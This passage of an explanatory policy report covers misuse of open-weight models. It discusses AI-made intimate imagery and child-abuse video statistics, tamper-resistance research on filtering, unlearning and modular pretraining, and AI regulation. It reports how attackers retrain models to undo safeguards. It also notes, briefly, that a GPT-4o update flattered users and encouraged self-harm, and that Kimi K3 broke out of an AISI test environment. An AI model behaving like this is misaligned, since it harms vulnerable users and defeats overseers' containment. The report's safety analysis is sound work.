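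Wan 2.x dominated both searches on Civitai, with 94% of the sexual videos and 91% of the others, and came a close second on Reddit. The Civitai figures are weak evidence that people chose it particularly for sexual material, because nearly everybody there used it. The Reddit figures are better evidence, since Wan's share of the sexual results was two and a half times its share of the others. The seven less-used families show the opposite pattern, with half of the ordinary results on Reddit and hardly any of the sexual ones.

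Kamachee and colleagues wanted to study NCII but counted all sexual content, because searching for NCII itself would have been legally risky and ethically doubtful, and people who make it tend to hide it. They assumed that a model popular for sexual content in general is also popular for abuse. They note that some sexual AI video is in a cartoon style, though none of the ten model families seemed to specialise in that.

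A larger difficulty is that realistic sexual video can show a person who doesn't exist, or one who agreed to it. The finding therefore assumes that people who make NCII use the same models as others who make realistic sexual video. This would be wrong if they prefer different ones, perhaps models that preserve a face well. The assumption still seems reasonable for the main finding, because both groups need a model that can produce realistic bodies and that many people have already adapted. But it can't support an estimate of how many videos show real people without their consent.

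The study also provides little evidence about whether open models are worse than closed ones, because it began with a list of open models. Most closed video services prohibit all sexual content. Alibaba said in its technical report that it filtered inappropriate material from Wan's training data, but it did not reply when Kamachee and colleagues asked how.

### Tools that run in a browser

People usually generate these images through online services rather than by downloading a model, according to *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026). Hugging Face offers such services as well as storing models. It hosts about 1.5 million "Spaces", small web applications, mostly written by members of the public, that let visitors try a model in the browser.

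Bouchaud and Semenzin tested the models behind the nine highest-ranked Spaces for editing images. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a woman and one plainly worded request to undress her, without trying to trick it. Seven of the nine complied. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, notes that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests.

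They also had a language model read the source code of popular Spaces that produce images or video. Senator Maggie Hassan puts the number at nearly 500 in a letter on the Joint Economic Committee's website (2026). About 3% of the Spaces checked the finished picture, and none checked the request or the uploaded photograph.

To learn what visitors actually wanted, Bouchaud and Semenzin put up image-editing Spaces of their own that recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. They did not advertise these as sexual, and they stored nothing that could identify a visitor. In one week, they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages:

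- 73%, or about 790, were sexual.
- 83% of the sexual requests, or about 650, asked the tool to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture. Of these people, 95% were women.
- 6.7% of the sexual requests, or about 53, concerned a minor.

Recognisable public figures accounted for only 3.6% of the requests, whereas the labels on Civitai are about celebrities. This difference suggests that counts of public model variants miss most of the victims. However, Bouchaud and Semenzin could not tell how many of the uploaded pictures showed real people and how many were themselves AI-generated.

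They regard 73% as a minimum, because Spaces that advertise sexual uses would attract more such requests. That is true of those Spaces, but the figure may be too high for ordinary ones. Visitors who got an error when trying to remove a background would probably have gone elsewhere, while those whom other services had refused had more reason to reword the request and try again. The records cannot show how many visitors retried. A language model also did most of the classifying, and people checked only a sample. The experiment is good evidence of heavy demand, but the share could easily be different on a tool that worked.

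In a response that Hassan's letter takes from a report in *Wired*, Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in how far the developers of some image-editing tools had adopted safeguards, and said it was working on this. It also said that it was not technically possible to filter requests or scan finished pictures across the whole platform.

The second reply has some merit, because each Space runs a program that its author wrote, and there may be no single point at which Hugging Face could insert a filter. But the company could test the applications without reading every request. A 5 August update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically checks whether a Space can produce NCII. AI Forensics ran it on Hugging Face and found Spaces that could. A small non-profit did this within about a week of publishing its report, so it is hard to believe that a company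 of Hugging Face's size could do nothing similar.

Like the hackers who used DeepSeek, the people responsible for this part of the abuse used a hosted service that someone could have supervised. Hugging Face runs the computers behind many of the Spaces and can take any of them down. Publishing the weights contributed by making it easy for many people to set up such tools and for users to find another when one disappears.

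### What the counts of discovered material mean

The most widely quoted figures on sexual images of children come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material online and has it removed. Its most recent annual figures, published in January 2026 and reported by Kamachee and colleagues, show that it found 13 photo-realistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025, a rise of 26,362%. Many of the videos included real and recognisable children.

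The percentage is so large partly because the starting number was only 13. Both numbers also count only the videos that the foundation's analysts found, so they leave out any that never left a private computer. The count can rise because people make more videos, because they share more of them where analysts can find them, or because analysts look harder. One offender who posts a large collection can also change it noticeably.

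But a better search alone is very unlikely to explain finding 265 times as many videos in a single year, and video models became good enough to produce realistic results in 2025. The real increase was therefore almost certainly large, but its exact size is unknown, and the figures do not show which models made the videos.

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects reports from online companies in the United States, received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. These are counts of reports, not images, and they include other kinds of exploitation, such as using a chatbot to write a guide to grooming children. They also depend on how diligently companies report.

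There is even less evidence for adults, because no comparable body searches for the images. Hawkins and colleagues cite surveys in which 15% of American high school students had heard about a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and 13% of British teenagers had some experience of one. Neither figure is a rate of victimisation, since far more people hear about or come across such an image than are the subject of one, but both show that the problem has reached ordinary schools.

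### What victims suffer

NCII causes psychological, financial and reputational harm, mostly to women and girls, according to the research that Kamachee and colleagues summarise. People also use the images for blackmail and harassment, where a threat to publish can cause much of the harm even if nobody else ever sees the picture.

The most detailed research predates the current tools. For *"It's Torture for the Soul"* (2021), Clare McGlynn and colleagues interviewed 75 people in the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand who had experienced image-based sexual abuse. Many said the abuse abruptly divided their lives into before and after. They also said the harm did not end, because they never knew who had seen the images or when they might reappear. Some withdrew from friends and family, or gave up ordinary uses of the internet.

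Many of those images were genuine photographs. Fakes may hurt less on average, since the person can truthfully say that the picture is not of her body. But this helps only with people who hear the denial and believe it, and an employer who finds the picture in a search may never mention it. A picture can also humiliate someone when viewers know it is fake, as when a whole class knows that a boy made it and passes it around anyway.

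A single image can do lasting harm. Anyone who receives a copy can keep it and post it again years later, so removal may not be final. Victims often know the person responsible, and a pupil may have to sit in the same room with them every day. If that person made a model variant to depict the victim, deleting the first image does not help much, because the variant can produce any number of new ones.

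The case for treating NCII as serious therefore does not depend on knowing the total. In the formula for added harm, the number of attempts is very uncertain, but the damage from a single success is high. The total does matter for other questions, such as how much a particular release added or whether a new law is working, and those remain hard to answer.

### Would closed weights have prevented it?

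Closed weights prevent this kind of abuse only if the company that holds them wants to prevent it. The clearest example is Grok, a closed model made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network X. xAI had deliberately allowed Grok to produce sexual video, which most large developers do not allow. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok's image editor to undress people in photographs, many of which other users had posted on X.

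Estimates of the volume differ. Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies deepfakes, counted 7,751 sexualised images in one hour on 8 January 2026, which Kamachee and colleagues give as the peak rate. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days up to 8 January, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. That averages about 11,000 an hour, more than the supposed peak, so the two cannot have counted the same thing. "Sexualised" also covers pictures of people in underwear or swimwear, so the number of nude images was lower. Even so, one closed model produced sexual images of real people in a few days on a scale that nobody has documented for any open model.

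After a public outcry, X first limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothing. These changes applied to every user at once, but they were incomplete. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that such images were still on Grok's website months later and disappeared after journalists asked about them.

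Opponents of open weights can point out that governments knew to press xAI, which could change the model's behaviour and delete the pictures it was hosting. Stability could do neither when people misused Stable Diffusion in the same way. Supporters can answer that the worst episode so far involved a closed model, and that it lasted as long as it did because the owner was slow to act. Both points are correct, so the Grok case shows that closed weights are not enough to prevent abuse, but it does not show that they make no difference.

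It is harder to judge what would have happened if every developer had kept its image models closed since 2022. The undressing websites already existed, and some would have kept using their older, cruder tools. Others might have trained their own models. Stability's chief executive put the computing cost of the first Stable Diffusion at about $600,000, a lot for a small criminal business but perhaps not for the largest of these sites. People would also have tried to trick the closed services, as they did with DALL-E 2.

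Still, without open models the abuse would probably have been smaller and less personal. Their most distinctive contribution was to let people train a variant on somebody's face, share it, and combine it with other variants made for pornography. A closed service can offer similar training, but it can also check the photographs customers upload and refuse to use them. Nearly 35,000 public variants of real people would have been very unlikely to accumulate on a service that seriously tried to stop them. The evidence supports a stronger conclusion here than it does for hacking.

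### Models that stay in circulation

Existing image models would remain even if every developer stopped publishing new ones. In December 2023, researchers reported that LAION-5B, the image dataset used to train the first Stable Diffusion models, contained CSAM. Its makers released a cleaned version in August 2024. By then many developers had trained models on the original, and Kamachee and colleagues write that those models are still commonly used.

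Removing an old model from a platform does not reliably get rid of it. In 2024, Stable Diffusion 1.5 disappeared from Hugging Face, seemingly in response to questions from two AI safety experts, who described this in IEEE Spectrum as a major triumph. When Hawkins and colleagues wrote their study some months later, it was back on the platform, with more than 3 million downloads a month. Many of those downloads were surely automatic or harmless, but anyone could still get the model.

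Kamachee and colleagues argue that restricting new models can still reduce harm, and they reject the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument that restrictions are useless because older models remain available. They argue that obstacles reduce the total harm even when some people get around them, and that the early choices of large developers and platforms shape what others later build and expect. Obstacles may help particularly against NCII, they add, because many of the people who make it are minors. A fifteen-year-old who has to find an old model and learn to use it, instead of typing a sentence into a web page, may well give up, even though a determined adult will not. Kamachee and colleagues compare this to online piracy, where one review found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%, although the material was still available to anyone who kept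 looking.

The comparison is imperfect because, unlike a person who can buy a film they cannot find for free, somebody who wants to humiliate a particular classmate has no lawful substitute. The jump in uploads after Flux is more direct evidence that new releases still matter. They probably matter more for video than for still pictures, because old open image models can already produce convincing photographs, while open video models were still improving quickly in 2025.

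## Can safeguards survive once weights are public?

Nobody can withdraw Stable Diffusion or DeepSeek V4-Pro, but developers can still choose how to build their next models. A model that stayed bad at hacking or at making sexual imagery, however people modified its weights, would be far less risky to publish. Researchers cannot yet build one. They can make some abilities slower and more expensive to restore, though how much slower depends heavily on the ability.

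Developers of closed models rely mostly on safeguards outside the model, such as filters, monitoring and account bans, which a downloaded copy lacks. Developers also cannot replace other people's copies of a faulty model. Casper and colleagues recount that OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after an April 2025 update made it flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm. OpenAI could not have done this with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

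Tse and colleagues point out that users can switch off a filter published alongside the weights, and the developer may never find out. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can easily remove ordinary safety training, and they have already done so to thousands of open-weight text models. Justin Cappos, who dismisses safeguards on open models, is therefore about right on both filters and trained refusals. A stronger safeguard has to change what the model is able to do. Casper and colleagues accept that enough further training will undo any safeguard, including this kind, so developers can only aim for tamper resistance, which means making a safeguard take a lot of effort to undo.

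### Leaving material out of the training data

The simplest way to keep a model from learning about a subject is to leave it out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tried this with language models of 6.9 billion parameters. Most of the researchers worked at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, or at the UK's AISI. They chose biological weapons as the subject and tested the models on public questions about related but harmless facts.

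The researchers searched the training data for documents that contained at least two terms from a list of biological terms. This caught about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training, all of which they removed. For the final stage, they also tried a milder version, in which a small classifier checked the documents the search had caught and put back roughly half. They then trained the models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

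The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. On the stricter version of the biology questions, they did no better than chance. The researchers then simulated an attack by training the models on 305 million tokens of biological text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as long as models protected by the best earlier methods.

That is a large improvement on a weak record, but the attack took 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which many people could afford to rent. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much. They think the attacker's main difficulty would be finding good text to train on. The datasets and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. This defence depends on the missing material being scarce, which is not true of every subject.

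Filtering also fails when somebody supplies the missing facts. In an "open-book" test, the researchers gave the filtered models a scientific abstract that contained the answer, and they performed well. Another method, circuit breaking, which scrambles the network's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up, did block these answers. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who retrained the model and gave it the text. This matters for any model that can search the web, although a person with the same search tool could often find the facts without the model.

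In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) made filtering more precise than in earlier work by removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the filtered model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, though frontier models are more than a thousand times larger than this one.

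Results outside these experiments are less consistent. Casper and colleagues note that filtering did little for gpt-oss when OpenAI tested it, and that developers publish too few details to explain why. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. Other researchers later trained it on such genomes and improved some of the abilities that the filter was meant to prevent, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). Nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filter, so the experiment cannot show how much of the lost ability this training restored.

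*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that the technique behind durable filters also lets a developer or a state suppress any information it does not want people to have. A government could keep a model from learning about a massacre as easily as about a pathogen. Users could still paste in the missing history, but only if they knew it was missing. Supporters value open weights partly because a developer's decisions stop binding users after release, but a tamper-resistant filter would continue to bind them.

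### Training that resists later changes

A developer can instead train a finished model to withstand tampering. Many methods for doing this are forms of "unlearning", further training that suppresses what the model knows about a subject. Some simulate an attacker's retraining and adjust the weights so that the simulated attack fails.

Developers of such methods often report that they withstand retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attacked them, the best resisted for only several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues. Part of this gap arises because one step can use many examples (16 in the *Deep Ignorance* attacks). Still, several hundred steps is little protection. Casper helped lead the *Deep Ignorance* study, so his comparison favours a method he worked on, but other groups have reached similar conclusions about unlearning.

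Methods that last longer tend to damage the rest of the model. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR, a prominent method, out of their comparison because earlier tests had found that it made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks, and that it still struggled to resist retraining. Retraining likely undoes such safeguards because training added late mostly hides knowledge without erasing it. Circuit breaking, for example, quickly stopped working after the researchers trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge. A company that adapted a circuit-broken model to its own documents could remove the safeguard without meaning to.

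Casper and colleagues suggested that resistance might last longer if developers built it in from the start. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested a version of this idea, again with medicine as the stand-in. They filtered medical documents out of the training data but set some aside. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on those documents, making the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical text an attacker would need to bring each model level with an unfiltered one.

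| Model size (parameters) | Filtering documents | Filtering words and phrases | Filtering documents, then unlearning | Filtering documents, with suppression throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
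| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

Suppression's advantage grew with model size. In the largest model, it increased the text required about 20-fold, from about 100,000 tokens to 2 million. Both amounts are still small, equivalent to about one novel and 20 novels.

The column for filtering documents is hard to reconcile with *Deep Ignorance*, in which filtered models resisted fine-tuning on 305 million tokens. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical articles, which improves as soon as it picks up their vocabulary and style, while *Deep Ignorance* tested models with factual questions. Glarou and Jaggi also used smaller models and tuned each attack to work as quickly as possible. The 305 million figure is therefore not a general measure of how much fine-tuning a filtered model can resist.

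Removing words and phrases makes it very hard for a model to pick up medicine by accident from the remaining text, and Rathi and Radford's figure of 7,000 reflects that difficulty. But the table shows that deliberately teaching the largest model medicine took only about twice as much text as it did with ordinary filtering.

### Keeping the ability in a removable part

Filtering produces a model that lacks the ability, so a developer that also wants to offer the full version to trusted users has to train a second model. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found a way to get both versions from one training run. Most of them worked at AE Studio, a software and research company, and two worked at Anthropic. Amodei cited this research in his July 2026 post for Anthropic as a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

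They added several small modules to each layer of an ordinary language model, one for each sensitive subject. During training, each batch of text carried a label that determined which parts of the network it could change:

1. With general text, the shared core of the network learned. Now and then a randomly chosen module was switched on as well, so that the core would work with or without it.
2. With text on a sensitive subject, the core and that subject's module worked together. The module always learned from the text, and the core learned from it only half the time.
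3. After training, the developer could delete a module. Most of what the model had learned about that subject went with it.

They tested this on an 800-million-parameter model with four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language. With a module deleted, the model did about as badly on that subject as a model trained on data with the subject filtered out, and about as well on everything else. Producing the five combinations they wanted took a fifth of the computing power that filtering would have needed. The results held for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

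The method was clearly better than filtering when the labels were incomplete, as they are in real conditions, since no developer can label everything. When the researchers removed half the labels, the filtered model learned the forbidden subjects as well as a normal model does after 85% of its training, so filtering achieved very little. The model with modules learned them only as well as a normal model does after 60%. Once a module has started to specialise in a subject, it seems to absorb much of the unlabelled text on that subject too.

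For an open release, the developer would delete the sensitive modules and publish the rest. It could keep the complete model on its own servers for approved users. This would protect against misuse without denying everyone the sensitive capabilities, but the developer would again decide who may use the complete model.

The evidence comes from conditions far from those of a frontier release. In the test of tamper resistance, the attacker had only about half a million tokens, some 600 times fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*, and Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the ability. The largest model was more than 500 times smaller than Kimi K3. Nobody has checked whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. The "cybersecurity" module was trained on academic papers, so a model that predicts such papers badly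 may still be able to break into a computer, particularly since the core was trained on a large collection of program code.

### Nudity and hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training data, such as facts about a virus, but works less well for general tendencies, such as producing insults, which a model can pick up from almost anything. Sexual imagery and hacking fit neither description exactly, and they differ from each other in how easily a developer can separate them from the rest of the data.

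An image model can learn to draw landscapes, buildings and clothed people without seeing any pornography. Stability AI removed adult pictures from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it released in November 2022. Kamachee and colleagues later searched the Civitai platform for sexual images made with the 1.x and 2.x models. They found at least 179,345 for the 1.x models and 128 for the 2.x models, and they present this as a success for filtering.

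Those numbers exaggerate the effect, because few people used the 2.x models for any purpose. Civitai had 37,075 sexual variants of the 1.x models, or 49 for every 100 other variants, and 186 of the 2.x models, or 20 for every 100. That implies about 76,000 non-sexual variants of the older models and only about 930 of the newer ones. The ratio of sexual to other variants did fall by more than half, but most of the drop in sexual variants came from people avoiding the newer models in general.

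The filter may have been the reason. One Reddit user wrote that people had abandoned version 2.0 because it could not produce sexual content. Another complained that it was also poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles, so it may have lost some general quality too. Being poor at depicting celebrities does help prevent fake nudes of them. But people who disliked the new version kept using the old one, and a developer that filters its data should expect to lose some users to a competitor that does not.

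The 186 sexual variants also show that people could put some of the ability back. A filter against biological weapons works in large part because good material is scarce, but pornography is free and plentiful, so sexual imagery, though easy to leave out of a model, is comparatively easy to restore. That may explain why Wan dominates sexual video on Civitai even though Alibaba said it had filtered the training data. Alternatively, the filter may have been weak.

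Unlearning can add a second obstacle. Kamachee and colleagues describe a method for image models that resisted up to 2,500 steps of retraining on sexual pictures while the model could still learn from harmless ones. Similar claims about language models have not held up well, so outsiders should test this one before anybody relies on it. Even so, having to retrain a model for a few thousand steps would stop many teenagers who want a sexual picture of a classmate. It would do little to stop people who make variants for others to download, since only one of them has to succeed.

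Few developers report trying any of this. Kamachee and colleagues read the English-language technical reports for ten popular open video models. Four mentioned filtering the training data, each in less than a paragraph. One described safeguards added after training, and none described testing whether a safeguard survived retraining. Some developers may have done more than they reported, but only one of the ten answered the researchers' questions.

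Hacking skill is much harder to separate from ordinary programming skill, because hackers and software engineers both read code, work out what it does, find mistakes, write programs and try again. A developer could delete every manual on attack techniques from the training data and still have a model with most of these skills. Casper and colleagues list the overlap between offensive hacking and defensive security as an open problem for filtering, and none of the experiments described above removed hacking skill.

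The medical experiments give a rough idea of how much removing hacking knowledge might harm a model's other abilities. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, suppressing medical knowledge raised the error on medical questions by 4.09 points on their scale, on biology by 0.59 and on general subjects by 0.16. The increase for biology, the neighbouring subject, was nearly four times that for general subjects. Ordinary programming and defensive security, which many customers pay for, are probably closer to hacking than biology is to medicine, so the model might lose more ability there.

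General weaknesses such as poor time management held gpt-oss back in OpenAI's hacking tests, and filtering security texts out of its training data would not keep a later model from overcoming them. The open-book problem is also worse for hacking, because an agent reads the target's code and documentation as it works and can look up a published flaw when it needs one.

A developer may still be able to keep some hacking skill out of a model by omitting the kind of hacking practice that Z.ai gave GLM-5.3. The model would have whatever hacking ability comes with good programming, but might lack the extra skill needed for the hardest attacks. An attacker who wanted to add that skill would need practice environments and a lot of computing power, which are harder to obtain than pornography.

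### Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Two Chinese developers now say, in effect, that they have separated their models' offensive cyber abilities from their other abilities. On 17 November 2026, Ding and Anderson of Bloomberg reported that Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it that month. Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to the same report, recent models from these companies and Alibaba are weaker at cyber offence but better at defence.

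If that is accurate, it would be the best evidence so far that developers can separate the two in a frontier model. But Ding and Anderson cite no test by anyone outside the companies, and they do not explain what Tencent or Moonshot did. If Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro to refuse attack requests, users can undo that cheaply, but the change should last longer if Moonshot left attack material or practice out of training. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material from training offers a good balance of cost and effectiveness but is "not perfect".

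The companies have a reason to make these claims. In October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. A developer that wants foreign users therefore benefits if officials believe its model is poor at hacking, but it also has a reason to actually make the model worse at hacking.

K3.1 Pro's weights are public, so outsiders can check the claim without Moonshot's permission. They could run K3 and K3.1 Pro on the same hacking tests, retrain K3.1 Pro as an attacker would, and test it again. They would also need to compare the two models on ordinary programming, because lower hacking scores would not be evidence of separation if K3.1 Pro had become worse at everything. They could start from K3's July ExploitBench result.

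Even a genuine reduction in K3.1 Pro's hacking ability has a limited effect while K3 remains available. Ding and Anderson note that K3 broke out of a test environment at AISI, though it did not then attack other companies' websites. Anyone who wants K3's hacking ability can still download the model. Weakening K3.1 Pro keeps attackers from getting something better than K3, and the benefit will grow only if its developer and others also weaken later releases.

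### Watermarks

A watermark, a hidden pattern in a model's output, can help people find out afterwards which model produced a picture or a text, but it does not prevent misuse. A closed service can add one to everything it produces. Many watermarks depend on the software that turns the model's calculations into words or pixels, and people who run their own copy of the model can replace that software. Developers can also train a watermark into the weights, which makes it harder to remove. However, a watermark that survives editing tends to be easier to notice, and Tse and colleagues warn that further training can remove even one trained into the weights.

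A watermark in an open model mainly helps detect images made by people who do not know about it or do not bother to remove it. That can still be useful to a school or a social network, since many people who generate intimate images are not experts. But a picture without a watermark may still be AI-generated. The watermark also identifies only the model, not the person who used it, because the developer of a downloaded model has no customer records to match it to.

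Related methods trace the models themselves. Researchers can compare two models' weights to judge whether one descends from the other, and can sometimes reconstruct a whole family tree, according to Casper and colleagues. A platform could use this to find renamed copies of a variant it has banned, and a developer could use it to enforce a licence. These methods work only on models that somebody has published or seized, so they cannot find a variant on a private computer. Proof of which model made a fake picture also comes too late for a person whose classmates have already shared it.

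## What do current laws and platform rules require?

Few developers report testing whether their safeguards survive retraining, so much depends on what the law requires of them before they publish weights and what it allows anyone to do afterwards. A rule can apply to the developer, the distribution platform, the application built on the model, the person who uses it, or the site where an image appears. None of the rules described here forbids publishing weights as such. Laws on intimate images mostly forbid acts, such as sharing a fake nude, and tools made for those acts. New policy on cyber misuse is mostly based on how capable a model is, regardless of how people use it.

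### Duties before release

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any general-purpose model offered in the EU, wherever its developer is based. The developer must keep technical documentation for the authorities, provide information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that releases the model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two requirements.

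A developer loses this exemption if its model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, though protection against theft achieves little once anyone can download the weights. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a package of amendments from July, changed much of the Act but not these duties.

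Kimi K3 is probably over the threshold of 10^25 training operations. By the usual estimate, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so it would reach 10^25 operations after about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained the older K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens and probably used more for K3.

K3 might not qualify for the exemption even below the threshold. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission said a licence is not free and open-source if some users must obtain separate commercial terms. Moonshot requires such terms for large companies that sell access to K3, and Meta does the same with Muse Spark Open.

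In the United States, by contrast, California's SB 53 very likely does not cover K3. The law, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. K3 would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach that figure, ten times what K2 used. Computing power is a convenient proxy for capability because a developer can calculate it before testing a model, but using it favours developers who get more out of fewer chips, as Chinese companies have had to learn to do because they have trouble buying them.

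| Rule | What triggers it | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | More than 10^25 training operations, or a decision by the Commission | Test the model, reduce risks, report incidents |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety plan and risk summaries, report incidents within 15 days |
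| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours |
| China's draft export ban | Ability to attack infrastructure, government networks or military targets | Not export the tool |

Neither American state exempts open weights or prohibits their release. A large developer covered by SB 53 can publish a dangerous model if it has described the risks honestly and followed its own plan. The plan must cover "catastrophic" risks, meaning those of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. That definition could include a very large cyberattack but not fake nudes, however many people make them.

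SB 53 also sets a baseline for part of the marginal-risk calculation. Developers may disregard dangerous information only if the public can already get it in similar form from a source other than an AI model. A developer therefore cannot disregard information its model gives out just because a competitor's model provides the same information. This avoids the compounding problem for information, but not for models that carry out attacks themselves.

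These laws are weakest after a model is released. The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require the developer to withdraw or recall a model, but a recall of K3 would affect only Moonshot's own download page.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that the code acknowledges how hard it is to monitor misuse of open weights. The code therefore asks developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model. It names four systemic risks that every signatory has to assess, which include cyber offence but not intimate imagery.

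A developer's licence can forbid misuse, but the developer can enforce it only against someone it can identify and sue. A bank may comply on its lawyers' advice, but other users may not. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that people used Meta's Llama models for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

### Washington's reluctance to restrict weights

US federal policy has mostly let developers decide whether to publish model weights, under presidents who disagreed on most other AI policy. In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden set reporting requirements for advanced models and asked the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) to study open weights. In July 2024 the NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting them. It recommended that the government collect evidence, monitor the most capable models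 and keep the ability to act if the risks grew.

President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, ending its reporting requirements. His AI Action Plan, published that July, moved federal policy from tolerating open weights to promoting them. It said open models were valuable to start-ups, researchers and customers who cannot send sensitive data to a closed service, and that American ones could become global standards. It let developers decide whether to publish their models' weights. The plan also called for federal experts to test frontier models for national security risks and to examine Chinese ones for political bias.

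The NTIA's recommendation depended on monitoring, and CAISI's assessments of Chinese models come closest to providing it. But neither the NTIA nor the Action Plan set a capability level that should trigger restrictions, so officials had no agreed test to apply in the summer of 2026, when they considered and then dropped a ban on American companies using Chinese weights.

That ban would have applied only to users, since no American rule could have stopped Moonshot from publishing. American export controls are not an obvious alternative, because they generally exclude technology already available to the public. The Commerce Department can restrict who uses a closed model such as Fable, but once a developer has lawfully published a model's weights, the department has no customer list and usually no legal power to restrict use. A government that relies on export controls therefore has a reason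 to prefer closed models, even if its official policy is to encourage open ones.

Federal policy may also weaken the state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his administration's approach. If the task force succeeded against California and New York, no general American law would require frontier developers to publish their safety plans.

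The UK has no equivalent of these laws either. In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues found that the UK had no framework aimed at open weights, although ministers had promised an AI bill. In September 2026 RUSI was still urging the government to clarify how its existing investigatory powers apply to such models. Police can ask an AI company for a suspect's account records, but when the suspect runs the model on his own machine, there is no company to ask and they would have to seize the machine.

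### China's draft export ban

China's Ministry of Commerce has proposed the rule that most directly restricts AI by capability. Its October 2026 draft would ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical national infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. According to Ding and Anderson, language models that officials consider "world-leading" could also face restrictions on use abroad. In mid-November the draft was still a proposal.

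The draft's effect on open models depends on whether posting weights on a public website counts as exporting them. If it does, Beijing could decide which of the leading open models the rest of the world gets. Charles Li of TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards its models' cyber abilities as strategic assets. A government with that view may want to keep those abilities at home, which is a different aim from keeping them from criminals. The draft would not stop hackers in China from using Chinese models, and several of the groups investigators caught using DeepSeek in 2026 were Chinese.

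Chinese developers have become more cautious, but the ministry's draft explains only part of this. Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3 and alerted organisations to vulnerabilities in August, two months before the ministry published anything. Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed in line with an older commercial policy. The weakened cyber functions in Tencent's Hy4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro are more consistent with the draft's timing. The government also sent other signals, including in early November, when an official at China's main economic planning body said it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers.

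China's 2023 rules for generative AI cover both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues say the rules mainly address content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and contain little about dangerous capabilities. The export draft would cover cyberattack capabilities, but its reported text contains nothing about image models, so Alibaba could continue publishing the weights of a video model such as Wan.

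### The EU's ban on making intimate images

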